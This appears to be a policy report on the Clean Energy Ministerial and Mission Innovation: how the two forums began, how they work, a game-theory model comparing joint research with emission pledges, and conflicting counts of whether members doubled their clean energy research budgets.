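# The Clean Energy Ministerial and Mission Innovation: their record, and whether joint technical work outlasts pledges

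## How two energy technology forums grew out of climate talks

The Clean Energy Ministerial (CEM) and Mission Innovation (MI) are forums in which the governments of large economies cooperate on energy technology. CEM, which began in 2010, works to put clean energy technology to use through a yearly meeting of energy ministers and joint projects between the meetings. MI began in 2015, when a group of governments promised to raise and coordinate their public spending on clean energy research. Neither forum can oblige a member to do anything. Both still exist, and both include the United States, China, India and the European Commission.

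The two forums came out of diplomacy over how far each country should cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Governments that cannot agree on limits often turn to joint research, testing or data, hoping this work will be easier to start and keep going. Whether it lasts longer than a promise to limit something is an open question. The question matters in energy, and it has begun to matter in artificial intelligence, where leading states have to decide how much safety research to share.

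### From the Major Economies Forum to Washington

In March 2009 President Barack Obama launched the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate (MEF), a series of talks among large developed and emerging economies. The talks were meant to prepare for the UN climate conference in Copenhagen that December, where governments hoped to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. The 1997 protocol capped the emissions of the largest historic emitters, but not those of China and other fast-growing economies. A Kyoto cap is an emission-style pledge, meaning a state's promise to limit or cut something it would otherwise do more of. The term covers both binding treaty caps and targets that countries set for themselves, as under the 2015 Paris Agreement.

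Leaders of 16 countries and the European Union met in L'Aquila, Italy, on 9 July 2009, alongside the G8 summit (Major Economies Forum, 2009). They launched a Global Partnership on clean energy technologies. The partnership gave officials work that did not depend on the treaty, and by December they had produced ten Technology Action Plans. Each plan contained an estimate of how far one technology could reduce emissions, examples of good policy, and a list of actions countries could take alone or together. This was joint technical work, meaning research, testing, data or standards that several states produce together or share.

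One or more countries led each plan, an arrangement that both later forums copied. The White House's *Fact Sheet* from Copenhagen lists Canada as the leader on advanced vehicles, India and Japan on efficient coal plants, Australia and the United Kingdom on carbon capture, and Italy and Korea on smart grids (electricity networks that use information technology to match supply and demand). Germany shared the lead on wind power with Denmark and Spain, which did not belong to the MEF. China did not lead any of the plans. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Major Economies Forum* describes the plans as "options" for government action, and no government had to take up any of them.

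During the Copenhagen conference, Steven Chu, the US energy secretary, invited his counterparts from the MEF and other countries to a first Clean Energy Ministerial (CEM) in Washington the following year. The US government was then still presenting its new technology programmes as an addition to a coming climate agreement. This timing suggests that CEM began as a supplement to a treaty and became something like a substitute only after Copenhagen failed. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gave a slightly different account in August 2010. It said that Copenhagen had produced no new climate plan, that the MEF governments had little immediate use for their ten documents, and that Chu called the ministers together to salvage the effort.

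Ministers from 24 governments came to Washington on 19 and 20 July 2010. Their governments accounted for more than 80 percent of global energy consumption, according to the US Department of Energy's *Press Fact Sheet*. They launched 11 initiatives, on subjects ranging from efficient appliances and electric vehicles to careers for women in energy. The ministers met behind closed doors on the first day and held a public forum on the second; the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2010) counted over 600 participants.

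The new subject changed the tone of the conversation. Carnegie reported that nobody at the meeting argued that the developed economies had caused climate change and should pay for it, or demanded that the fast-growing ones accept emissions caps. Carnegie thought the initiatives might even become a "Plan B" to succeed Kyoto. But it also noted that, in moving from the ten plans to the 11 initiatives, ministers had skipped household energy use and given little attention to the plan that called for closing or renovating old coal-fired power stations. This is probably a predictable result of letting governments choose their own projects, since they have good reason to avoid the awkward ones.

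Many of those present said that the ministerial should not be confused with the climate negotiations, where India was resisting binding targets. Scientific American reported a US Department of Energy estimate that the initiatives, if they reached their full potential, would reduce the world's electricity needs by about 1,500 terawatt-hours by 2030, when the world was on course to add more than 14,000. Carnegie was concerned that after such events senior officials return to more pressing business, money is short, and researchers stay with their existing work.

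### The launch of Mission Innovation

By 2015 governments were no longer waiting for treaty talks to fail before cooperating on technology. On 30 November, at the opening of the Paris climate conference, 20 governments launched MI alongside the negotiations. In Mission Innovation's *Joint Launch Statement* (2015), each pledged to "seek to double" its public investment in clean energy research and development over five years. This is a spending pledge, a state's promise to raise its own budget for a purpose, whereas an emission-style pledge is a promise to reduce something.

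Governments said in the signed statement that they would "seek to" double their spending and "may" pursue joint research. They used "commit" only for working closely with business and for publishing information on their research every year. The US government had used stronger language a day earlier in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), where the 20 countries "are committing to double" their investments. The statement put a spending pledge and an offer of joint technical work into one document, and MI has combined the two ever since. CEM consists almost wholly of joint technical work. Neither forum asks its members for a pledge of the kind countries make on emissions.

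Mission Innovation's members promised to double their spending on clean energy research and development, but the launch statement contained no rule for setting the baseline, the starting level against which the increase is measured. At the launch, IISD (2015) put current spending at an estimated $10 billion a year, which would rise to about $20 billion, and Leggett (2015) gave the same goal in *Doubling Research and Development for Clean Energy*, a briefing for the US Congress. Six months later the members published their individual plans, and Mission Innovation (2016) announced a baseline of about $15 billion and a goal of around $30 billion a year by 2021. National budgets cannot have grown by half in six months. The European Commission had joined as the 21st partner and governments had now declared their own figures, so the higher total most likely comes from a different way of counting.

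The total also depended heavily on the United States. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Mission Innovation Tackles Clean Energy Challenges* (2016) explained that the country planned to go from $6.4 billion in fiscal year 2016, over two fifths of the $15 billion total, to more than $12 billion by the end of 2020. Meeting the joint goal therefore depended a good deal on what the US Congress voted each year. Indonesia's energy minister promised a larger proportional increase, raising the state's clean energy research budget ninefold.

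A group of private investors around Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates announced the Breakthrough Energy Coalition at the same time. Pew counted 28 wealthy individuals from 10 countries, who pledged billions of dollars for early-stage energy technology. Governments would pay for the research, and the investors would put long-term capital into the companies that emerged from it. They would look for these opportunities within the MI countries. The coalition was independent of the governments, and its money did not count toward the doubling.

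### How the Clean Energy Ministerial works

CEM operated on informal understandings until 2016, when its members wrote them down in a framework. The draft sent to ministers is annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Commission Decision on the endorsement on behalf of the European Union* (2016). The draft's closing clause rules out any legally binding obligation between members. The rest of the text, which often uses "should" and "may", describes who can belong, who decides, and how projects start and stop.

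To join, a government must have its minister endorse the framework, take an active part in two CEM projects for at least a year, and face no objection from any existing member. It can leave on 90 days' written notice. The closest thing to a penalty is loss of membership, which a government may face if neither its minister nor a deputy attends the annual meeting for two years running and it takes no active part in any project. The steering committee should first talk to the government and look for ways to keep it in. Membership does not depend on a country's emissions or budget.

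Most of that work happens in workstreams, the CEM projects that only interested members join. A workstream can be an initiative, which is technical and lasts three years or more, or a campaign, which usually lasts a year or two and seeks public commitments to a particular goal, such as a share of electric vehicles in new sales. An initiative needs at least three members, a detailed work plan and enough resources to carry it out. It does not need the agreement of the other CEM members, so a member that dislikes a project will find it hard to stop the others.

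After three years, the participating ministers have to reconfirm a CEM initiative annually, and a panel of independent experts should review it at regular intervals. The initiative lapses unless somebody wants to continue it. Closures are therefore normal in CEM, and a closure by itself is little evidence of the forum's health.

Two or three governments lead each initiative, and a coordinator, often an international organisation, does much of the daily work. According to the Clean Energy Ministerial's brochure *Advancing Clean Energy Together* (2024), Denmark and Germany lead the work on long-term energy scenarios, which the International Renewable Energy Agency carries out, and the UN's industrial development agency coordinates an initiative on cutting emissions from steel, cement and concrete. The brochure lists 29 members, including Russia, and another 26 governments that take part in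 the forum's activities without being members.

A light structure oversees the workstreams. Ministers set priorities at an annual meeting, which a different member hosts and pays for each year. Between meetings, a steering committee of roughly six to eight members gives direction by consensus. Proposals that affect the whole forum pass if no member objects. A small secretariat handles organisation, publicity and fundraising, but it is expressly "not an independent implementing entity" and cannot run its own projects. The US Department of Energy housed it in the early years. In 2016 ministers agreed to set up a multilateral secretariat at the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris, which made CEM less dependent on the United States, its founder. According to the IEA's *Clean Energy Ministerial*, members reaffirmed the framework in 2021, and the agency now coordinates six of CEM's 20 workstreams.

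### How Mission Innovation works, and how it changed

MI set up a similar structure. At their first meeting, in San Francisco in June 2016, its ministers formed a steering committee and adopted a framework document. The secretariat had no permanent international host in the first phase; the Climate Initiatives Platform's *Mission Innovation* lists a head of secretariat with an address at the British business ministry. In January 2026 the IEA announced that it would host the secretariat, with the approval of all 24 MI members. Mission Innovation's *Steering Committee* page lists the European Commission as chair and Brazil as vice-chair, and also names Chinese and Australian officials.

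Members' joint work has changed more than the organisational structure. According to Poponi's *Mission Innovation* (2026), the first phase had three pillars: a promise to double spending, a platform for sharing information, and a "soft" framework for cooperation that included eight Innovation Challenges. Each Innovation Challenge was a research topic, such as smart grids, carbon capture or affordable heating and cooling for buildings, on which interested members exchanged results and looked for joint projects. Few members kept the spending promise. Poponi counts seven, based on members' own reports, while *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023), by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts only the United Kingdom.

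The joint statement of Mission Innovation (2021), which opened the second phase, replaced the doubling target with a softer pledge that each member "seeks to sustain, and wherever possible increase" its spending. Under the statement, every member should also describe a national plan for clean energy innovation, report on its progress, and take a demonstrable leading role either in a Mission or in the Innovation Platform, the successor to the earlier information-sharing work. Taking part in joint work thus became a condition of membership, whereas in 2015 joint research had been optional and the spending pledge had come first. Indonesia and Mexico, both founding members, did not sign.

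A Mission is an alliance of governments, companies, investors and research institutes with a stated goal for 2030. Mission Innovation started with three. China, Italy and the United Kingdom led the one on power, which aimed to show that electricity systems in different climates can run on up to 100 percent variable renewable energy, mainly wind and sun, at a reasonable cost. Mission Innovation named Australia, Chile, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union as leaders of the one on hydrogen, and Windtech International reported that its goal was a price of $2 per kilogram. Denmark, the United States and Norway led the one on shipping. Four more Missions followed, on carbon dioxide removal, cities, heavy industry and biorefineries (plants that make fuels and chemicals from biological material).

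The seven goals vary considerably in how precisely they can be checked. According to Mission Innovation's *Missions*, ships able to run on zero-emission fuels should make up at least 5 percent of the deep-sea fleet by 2030, and removal technologies should achieve a net reduction of 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The goal for heavy industry is "cost competitive solutions", with no figure attached. Each Innovation Challenge had a subject, to which the Missions add a date and, in most cases, a number. But no single government has promised to supply any share of the ships or the carbon dioxide reduction, so no member would have broken a promise if such ships made up only 3 percent of the fleet.

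### How little of the money is pooled

Almost none of the money in the large totals associated with both forums comes from a common fund. Funding is pooled when several states pay into one budget. Coordinated funding stays in national budgets, and governments only share their plans or time their calls for research proposals to match. MI's $15 billion a year was coordinated at best. Each partner "independently determines" its own funding strategy, and the total is the sum of national figures that would mostly have existed without MI. For members that only reported their spending each year, MI did no more than list their budgets alongside the others.

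CEM asks its members for voluntary contributions to the secretariat, to particular workstreams or to a central trust fund. Members can also contribute in kind, by lending staff or hosting a workshop. The amounts were small from the start. The US Department of Energy's *Fact Sheet* (2010) announced at least $50 million over five years for the Clean Energy Solutions Centers, a 2010 initiative that offered policy advice to developing countries. One third of that was new money, or a little over $3 million a year.

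The Copenhagen announcements of 2009 included one larger sum that governments pooled. Of a $350 million package over five years, $250 million was for a World Bank fund for renewable energy in low-income countries. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland had already pledged $200 million on condition that total contributions reached $250 million, and the United States met that condition by promising $50 million. The World Bank had long experience of holding other governments' money, which neither CEM nor MI has ever been set up to do.

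Two countries can sometimes agree on joint funding more readily than twenty. In January 2011 the US Department of Energy announced work plans for a US-China Clean Energy Research Center with $150 million over five years, half from each country and partly from private sources. The closest thing to joint funding around MI today is its work with two European-led partnerships, which combine the research programmes of more than 30 countries to support joint projects. The Driving Urban Transitions Partnership (2026), one of the two, reports over €500 million for more than 150 projects since 2019. That averages around €70 million a year. Even if one credits all of it to MI, it equals roughly half a percent of what the members were already spending in 2016.

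Because each government keeps its own budget, one that leaves takes away only its own money and staff, and the others can carry on without rewriting a common budget. But separate budgets make it hard to know what the forum achieved. A minister can present a research programme as a contribution to MI even if parliament would have funded it anyway. Crediting the forum with an increase in spending therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

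### Three senses of lasting

Because members can come and go and projects are supposed to end, "lasting" can mean either that the organisation still meets or that its members still pay and work. Both forums are doing well by the first standard, as Germany and the IEA will co-host their 2027 meetings in Paris (IEA, 2026). But ministers may keep meeting every year after the workstreams have lost their staff, and a government may remain a member long after cutting the budget it promised to raise.

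Output survives if useful results still appear. It can outlast the meetings and the contributions, since engineers can keep using a test method or data set after the group that made it has dissolved. It can also stop while the meetings continue. Output is the hardest of the three to observe. Meetings produce communiqués and contributions appear in budgets, but the effect of a technical report on a later decision is rarely recorded. Mission Innovation's technical advisers praised the Missions for their reports, prizes and demonstration projects, but found that the Missions had difficulty evaluating their own impact. They suggested that the Missions survey stakeholders and look for mentions by third parties.

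## Theory: when joint research holds together better than emission pledges

A state that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but every country shares the benefit. Each government therefore has a reason to let others make the cuts and still benefit, which economists call free riding. No authority above the states can make them join a climate treaty or keep to it, so much of the theory concerns self-enforcing agreements, which each party prefers to keep even without outside punishment.

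According to *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (2021), governments need reasons to accept a demanding climate commitment, to comply with it, and not to withdraw later. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that tightening the Kyoto Protocol's limits would achieve nothing unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance. Trade restrictions might do that, but Barrett thought that restrictions strong enough to work could lack credibility and legitimacy. Joint research appeals to governments partly because it might make such punishment unnecessary.

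### A pledge among ten states

In a simple model of ten identical states, an emissions cut costs the state that makes it 5 units and gives every state, including that one, a benefit of 1. A state that cuts alone therefore loses 4. If all ten keep a pledge to cut, each receives 10 at a cost of 5, for a net gain of 5. But a state that breaks the pledge while the other nine keep it gains 9. Whatever the others do, each state is better off by 4 if it does not cut, so all ten break the pledge and gain nothing.

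A smaller group might hold together by agreeing that everyone stops if one member leaves. Five states that cut emissions together each receive 5 and pay 5, so they break even. If one left, the remaining four would lose 1 each by carrying on, so their threat to stop is believable. With six members the threat is not believable, because the remaining five could continue without a loss while the sixth benefited from their cuts without making its own. In this example, a pledge can survive only among states that gain nothing from it, while the five outsiders gain 5 each.

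### What research changes

Now suppose that research costing 20 lowers the cost of a cut from 5 to 0.8. Each state still gains 1 from its own cut, more than the cut costs, so every state cuts without being asked. Each receives 10 and pays 0.8, a gain of 9.2 before the cost of the research. Nobody has to monitor or punish anyone, because a state that stopped cutting would make itself worse off by 0.2.

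States can still free ride on the research bill. No state would pay 20 by itself to gain 9.2. A coalition of *k* states that shares the bill equally will pay if *k* × 9.2 is at least 20. This requires *k* to be at least about 2.2, so the smallest coalition willing to fund the research has three members.

| States sharing the bill | Each pays | Each payer's net gain | A payer's gain if it leaves |
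|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.00 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.67 | 2.53 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 9.20 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 7.20 | 9.20 |

If one member leaves a coalition of three, the other two would have to pay 10 each for a gain of 9.2, so they abandon the research and the leaver loses its net gain of 2.53. In a coalition of ten, any one state can leave and still use the result, because the other nine would rather pay 2.22 each than go without. Members can drop out one after another until only three remain. Those three still pay for the research and all ten states still cut emissions, so free riding changes only who pays, whereas free riding on an emission pledge undoes the cuts themselves.

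Three states still have to pay, however. A payer gains 2.53 and an outsider 9.2, so every state would prefer that others pay. Because the ten states in the model are identical, none of the 120 possible trios is more likely than another, and all ten states might wait. Real states differ, and those with the largest economies or the most to gain are the most likely to pay, much as MI relied on the United States.

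In symbols, let *N* be the number of states, *b* the benefit that one cut brings to each of them, *c* the old cost of a cut, *c′* the new cost and *R* the cost of the research. The general conditions are these:

- If *b* < *c* < *Nb*, a cut is worth its cost to the group but not to the state making it, so states want a pledge and are tempted to break it.
- If *c′* < *b*, every state cuts unprompted after the research and gains *g* = *Nb* − *c′*.
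- A coalition of *k* states will fund the research if *kg* ≥ *R*. The smallest such coalition is *R*/*g* rounded up, and it exists only if that number is no larger than *N*.
- Every member is indispensable if (*k* − 1)*g* < *R*, which holds for the smallest willing coalition and for no larger one.

Research that costs less than 9.2 needs no agreement, because one state will pay for it alone. Research costing 80 would need nine states and would fail if any of them left. Each would gain only about 0.3, so a small disappointment would be enough to drive them out. In this model, a large coalition can hold together only if the project costs nearly as much as it is worth to its members.

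### When a cheaper cut is still too expensive

This argument requires *c′* to be below *b*. If the new cost were 2, a state would pay 2 for a benefit of 1, so no state would cut emissions unprompted, and research without a pledge would achieve nothing. Research would still be useful alongside a pledge, because ten states would save 30 on their cuts for a research bill of 20, and the gain from breaking the pledge would fall from 4 to 1. But the states would need the pledge, with all its problems, for the research to be worth funding.

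Economists have disagreed about how often technology can get states out of this trap. Barrett's *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006) concluded that focusing on breakthroughs does not generally improve the prospects for a treaty. It made an exception for technologies with increasing returns, which become cheaper or more useful as more countries adopt them. Suppose the cost of 2 falls by 0.2 for every other state that has already switched. A state that switches alone still loses. But once six have switched, the seventh pays only 0.8 and follows without a treaty. When all ten have switched, each pays 0.2 and none wants to go back. A treaty would only have to get the first six to switch.

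In *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, Hoel and de Zeeuw (2010) showed in reply that attention to the research and development stage can widen the possibilities for cooperation even without increasing returns. In the ten-state example, a much simpler version of this idea, states cooperate to pay for the research and then adopt the technology without needing further cooperation. The example also shows how much their argument depends on the size of the breakthrough.

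Oil tankers are the usual example of a tipping point. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978 governments agreed instead to require separate tanks for ballast water, the seawater that keeps an empty ship stable. Once all the major ports demanded the equipment, shipowners could hardly avoid it. This is about as direct a comparison of a limit and a technology standard as exists, and the standard did far better. But it also relied on threats and penalties. Before the agreement, the United States had threatened to impose its own standards and close its ports to ships that failed them. The treaty then allowed ports to detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

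It is doubtful that climate technologies have tipping points of this kind. De Coninck, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *International technology-oriented agreements to address climate change*, called Barrett's claim that they do "highly speculative". Standards would have to cover a very wide range of products, and some technologies will always cost extra. A power station that captures its carbon dioxide, for example, needs more equipment than one that does not, however many countries build them. A power source that became cheaper than coal would easily pass the test, and a technology with enough local benefits might too. If a state's cut also brought it cleaner air worth 1.5 units, even a cost of 2 would be low enough.

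### Easy to join, limited in effect

Joint research is only one form of technology cooperation between governments. De Coninck and colleagues distinguished four kinds of agreement and judged them on several criteria, including how readily states take part and how much emissions fall.

Agreements to share knowledge and coordinate are the cheapest kind. The Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum, which the United States launched in 2003 to promote carbon capture, grew from 13 members to more than 20, but its charter required members to do little more than send delegates to two meetings a year. De Coninck and colleagues could not establish that it had any direct effect on research. Agreements on research, development and demonstration (RD&D) include jointly funded projects and mutual promises to expand national programmes. They seem to work best for fundamental research in which no company yet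 has a stake. Agreements to transfer technology to poorer countries can reduce emissions substantially if donors provide a great deal of money. Mandates, standards and large financial incentives for using a technology can also reduce emissions substantially, but they cost more and are harder to agree on.

In their view, only this last group could replace an emission limit, while the other kinds work better as a supplement to one. By this classification, most of CEM's work is knowledge sharing, and MI combines knowledge sharing with a mutual promise to expand national research. States readily join agreements of these kinds, but the agreements do little to reduce emissions unless something else makes people adopt the technology.

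MI's original spending pledge also differs from the coalition of three because MI had 20 founding members. Most could expect the research to go ahead without them, like the members of the coalition of ten. A government that promises to raise its own research budget is then as tempted to leave the work to others as one that promises to cut emissions, because it pays for the research while other countries share the knowledge.

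De Coninck and colleagues describe Barrett's earlier proposal for getting round this in a common research fund. When a country joins, all the others raise their contributions by a set amount, and when one withdraws, they lower them, so each member's decision affects the whole budget. In the most extreme version, the members cancel the research if anyone leaves. In the ten-state example, this would turn a gain of 2 from leaving into a loss of 7.2. But the nine remaining states would each lose almost 7 units by carrying out the threat, so a government might reasonably expect them not to. De Coninck and colleagues also worried, among other things, that payments into the fund might replace money that countries were already spending at home.

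### Uncertainty, patents, rivalry and time

The example assumes that the research succeeds. If it has an even chance of success, the expected gain per state falls to 4.6 and the smallest willing coalition grows from three to five. Below a chance of about 22 percent, even ten states would not pay. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg, in *Non-cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology*, treat a breakthrough as an uncertain event that investment makes more likely. They find that when research also benefits other countries, it leads to "double free-riding", in which states can leave both research and emission cuts to others.

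The three could patent the technology and charge the other seven for it, but the fees would cover little of the bill. Each outsider gains only 0.2 from its own decision to cut emissions, so a higher fee would stop it cutting, and seven fees of 0.2 would raise 1.4 against a bill of 20. Barrett (2009) therefore favoured public money for basic research that patents do not reward, along with a price on carbon. Two research programmes linked to the IEA, on coal and on greenhouse gases, did restrict access by giving their publications free only to paying members. That gives countries and companies a reason to pay, but fewer people learn from the work.

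A government that hopes to sell a new technology may fund it without any agreement, but may also refuse to share it. De Coninck and colleagues expected concerns over intellectual property to grow as joint work moved from basic research toward products nearly ready for sale. States may also want to keep a technological lead for themselves, especially in AI, so they may be least willing to share the most valuable research.

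Pledges look more stable when states deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose all ten stop cutting emissions for good as soon as one breaks the pledge. The offender gains an extra 4 this year and loses 5 in every year after that, so it does better to keep the pledge if it values each year's gains at more than four ninths of the previous year's. Most governments are probably at least that patient, so in theory this threat could sustain the pledge. But the nine that kept their promises would also lose 5 a year each if they carried out the threat, so they have a strong reason to overlook the offence. Retaliation works better in trade, where a country can aim a tariff at the offender. In climate policy, as de Coninck and colleagues point out, the equivalent is to emit more, which an offending state has little reason to fear.

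Joint research becomes less stable over time. Once three states have spent half of the 20 needed, two of them can finish the job for 5 each, so the third can leave without stopping the work. A change in circumstances can also end a project. In July 1980 the United States, Japan and Germany agreed to share the cost of SRC-II, a plant to turn coal into liquid fuel. It would have cost about $1.5 billion, with the United States paying half and each partner a quarter. Oil prices then stabilised, the fuel seemed less urgent, and the project ended in the Reagan administration's budget cuts. The ten-state coalition is just as vulnerable to such changes. If the benefit of a cut fell from 1 to 0.7, no state would make one at a cost of 0.8, and the research would be worthless.

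The model therefore predicts, under rather demanding conditions, that a research body's output will last, but it gives little reason to expect the body itself to last. A successful coalition could dissolve as soon as it had its result, because the emission cuts would continue without it.

### Why a long life may mean little

A technology forum might outlast a treaty that limits emissions because joint work is sturdier, or because the forum's members never had to do much. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) made the general case for the second explanation. Other scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaties with hardly any punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accepted the observation but argued that states choose which treaties to sign, and seldom spend years negotiating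 one they expect to break. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces.

In their account, the important feature of an agreement is its depth, which in practice they measure by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their example is two states that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 percent survives if the penalty for cheating is two periods of retaliation. A deeper treaty needs a longer penalty, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a reduction of more than about 37 percent. The relationship between depth and punishment matters more than the exact figures, which depend on the model's assumptions.

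The examples Downs and colleagues give are mostly treaties that limit something. SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. They put the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in the same group, arguing that most of the reductions came before countries ratified it. De Coninck and colleagues consider the protocol a success that brought very large reductions. The two judgements differ mainly over what would have happened without the agreement, which nobody can observe directly.

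The argument also applies to research forums if a forum's depth is defined as the research or deployment that its members would not have paid for otherwise. The coalition of three is deep by this definition, since none of its members would spend 6.67 alone. A forum that only adds up existing national budgets has no depth, but governments have little reason to leave it, so it could go on meeting for decades. MI softened its spending pledge in 2021 and still exists, which is consistent with the idea that a forum can last longer by demanding less of its members, but does not prove it.

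Shallow cooperation can still be valuable. Some agreements bring large benefits and create no temptation to cheat, such as agreements on how to test a machine. The IEA's research agreements, for example, helped to produce common test procedures for wind turbines. A country that used its own method would mostly inconvenience itself. Such an agreement lasts because it suits everyone, so its success is little evidence that the same countries could share a heavy burden.

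### Whether shallow cooperation deepens

Another reply to Downs and colleagues is that shallow agreements are a sensible place to begin. Keohane and Victor (2013), in *The Transnational Politics of Energy*, recommend that small groups of relevant countries look for commitments that fit their national interests as far as possible. These commitments will usually be shallow at first. But governments that report to each other learn what the others are doing, and officials come to trust their counterparts. Companies that profit from the cooperation may lobby for more of it. All this can change a country's interests, and it may accept a commitment it would have found too demanding ten years earlier.

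Trade is the best example. Governments began with the easier tariff reductions after the Second World War and moved on to the far more demanding rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s. Downs and colleagues cite the same history for their own side, because members strengthened the penalties as cooperation deepened. Under the older system, either party to a dispute could block a ruling against it. The WTO adopts rulings automatically unless every member objects, and the winner may retaliate if the loser does not comply. The ozone treaty deepened with the help of a fund that richer countries set up in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs. Donors pledged $2.1 billion to it between 1991 and 2005. CEM and MI have no comparable penalties and very little pooled money.

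Downs and colleagues conceded that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had done more for international cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But they objected that policymakers knew little about how to bring about such changes deliberately. Joint energy research is an attempt to do so through technology.

Some evidence suggests that even light agreements affect the research itself. An OECD paper, *International Technology Agreements for Climate Change*, used patents from 33 countries between 1970 and 2009 to test whether membership of the IEA's research agreements led inventors in different countries to work together. It found a significant effect and estimated that wider membership would raise joint invention in wind power and fuel cells by about 90 percent. This is encouraging because these agreements mostly run on existing national budgets.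 However, countries whose researchers already work together may be more likely to join, which would make the agreements look more effective than they are. A joint patent also does not show that anyone spent more on research, or that the invention made emission cuts cheap enough for states to want them.

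## Budget data: whether members doubled research spending, and why

Mission Innovation's members promised to double their research spending, so their budgets are the most direct test of the forum. Every published count, including Mission Innovation's own, shows that total spending fell well short of doubling between 2015 and 2020. The counts differ widely on the size of the increase and on which governments kept their promise.

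### Rival counts of the same five years

Mission Innovation reported that by the end of 2020 its members were spending $5.8 billion a year more on clean energy RD&D than at the start, and that the extra spending over the five years totaled $18 billion. The two figures are consistent, because raising annual spending by $5.8 billion in equal yearly steps would add a little over $17 billion in total. Doubling the declared baseline of $15 billion a year in equal steps would have added $45 billion.

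The $5.8 billion is 39 percent of the $15 billion that governments declared in 2016, though Mission Innovation did not express it as a percentage and not all of those governments kept reporting. ITIF's *Omission Innovation 2.0* (2019) noted that the United States had stopped under the Trump administration, although it remained a member. More detailed figures in Mission Innovation (2021) cover 18 members whose combined spending rose 60 percent in four years, from $8.1 billion to $13 billion. China accounted for about $2 billion of that increase, and the European Commission, Japan and the United Kingdom for about 9 percent each. Poponi adds that the reporting members put $1.4 billion into 70 new international collaborations.

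Gallagher and Myslikova, of Tufts University's Climate Policy Lab, reached a lower figure. *The Important Outcomes of Mission Innovation*, their summary of an article they had just published in *Nature Energy*, puts the increase in member governments' spending since 2015 at almost 40 percent. The summary appeared shortly before the ministers met in September 2020, so its count cannot include final budgets for that year. Gallagher and Myslikova accepted that members had missed the target but still considered the forum a success.

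ITIF put the increase at only 16 percent between 2015 and 2020 for the 19 members with usable data. In its table, only the United Kingdom doubled its spending, with a 113 percent increase. Australia, Chile, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Spain cut theirs.

The 16 percent figure understates the growth in total spending. ITIF's totals rise from $21.1 billion to $26.8 billion, an increase of 27 percent. The lower figure matches the simple average of the percentages in the table's 20 rows, which counts Chile, whose budget fell by $7 million, equally with the United States, whose budget rose by $2.4 billion. Excluding Belgium, which is in the table but was not a member, still gives an increase of 27 percent. The six members that cut their budgets had accounted for less than 6 percent of spending in 2015. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom accounted for more than 70 percent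 of the increase.

| Count | Period | Coverage | Increase | Members listed as doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Innovation, end of first phase | 2015–2020 | Members' own reports | $5.8 billion a year | Canada, Chile, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom |
| Mission Innovation, year earlier | Four years from baseline | 18 members, including China | $4.9 billion a year (60%) | Chile, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom |
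| Gallagher and Myslikova | From 2015, before final 2020 data | Member governments | Almost 40% | None listed |
| ITIF, headline | 2015–2020 | 19 members, without China or India | 16% | United Kingdom |
| ITIF, change in its totals | 2015–2020 | The same members plus Belgium | $5.7 billion a year (27%) | United Kingdom |

The increases of $5.8 billion and $5.7 billion are similar only by coincidence. China accounted for much of the first but is missing from the second. The United States accounted for over two fifths of the second but had stopped reporting its spending to Mission Innovation.

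### Baselines, and Japan's figures counted both ways

Members chose their own baselines and published them only after making the promise. IEA slides from 2016 describe the earlier $10 billion baseline as a rough estimate, to be improved once governments had reported, which accounts for the jump to $15 billion. The slides also show a possible path to the goal, with spending growing by an average of 15 percent a year. In ITIF's totals, spending grew by about 5 percent a year.

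A government that picks its own baseline can leave out most of its budget. Japan pledged to double a baseline of 45 billion yen to 90 billion. But ITIF found in the IEA's database that Japan had invested 280 billion yen in clean energy RD&D in 2015, so the pledge applied to less than a sixth of the total.

If Japan had added exactly the 45 billion yen it promised and changed nothing else, its spending would have risen 100 percent against its chosen baseline, but only 16 percent against its whole budget, from 280 billion yen to 325 billion. The published results are close to this. Mission Innovation lists Japan as having doubled its spending, and ITIF's table shows a 15 percent rise. Japan's 9 percent share of the $4.9 billion increase is about $440 million, and ITIF's table shows an increase of $437 million, though the match is partly luck because the two counts use different prices and probably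 different final years. Japan does seem to have added real money, and the two percentages differ almost entirely because they use different baselines.

Italy did something similar on a smaller scale, setting a baseline of €222 million when it was already investing about €400 million. Doubling that baseline would have raised its whole budget by 56 percent. According to ITIF, only the United States used its full clean energy budget as its baseline. Doubling would therefore have cost the United States over $6 billion a year and Japan about $0.4 billion. Rules for setting baselines would have prevented this inconsistency, but some governments might then have refused to sign.

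### Technologies, prices and missing countries

Members also differ in what they count as clean energy. Several left nuclear power and carbon capture out of their baselines, according to Mission Innovation. Its secretariat found that eight members that report to both Mission Innovation and the IEA counted up to 70 percent of their public energy research budgets toward the pledge. China used a broader definition. ITIF calculated that $1.2 billion of the increase of about $2.6 billion that China reported for 2015 to 2018 went to "cleaner fossil fuels" other than carbon capture. International definitions of low-carbon energy do not normally include such spending. The remaining $1.4 billion went to renewables, nuclear power and carbon capture.

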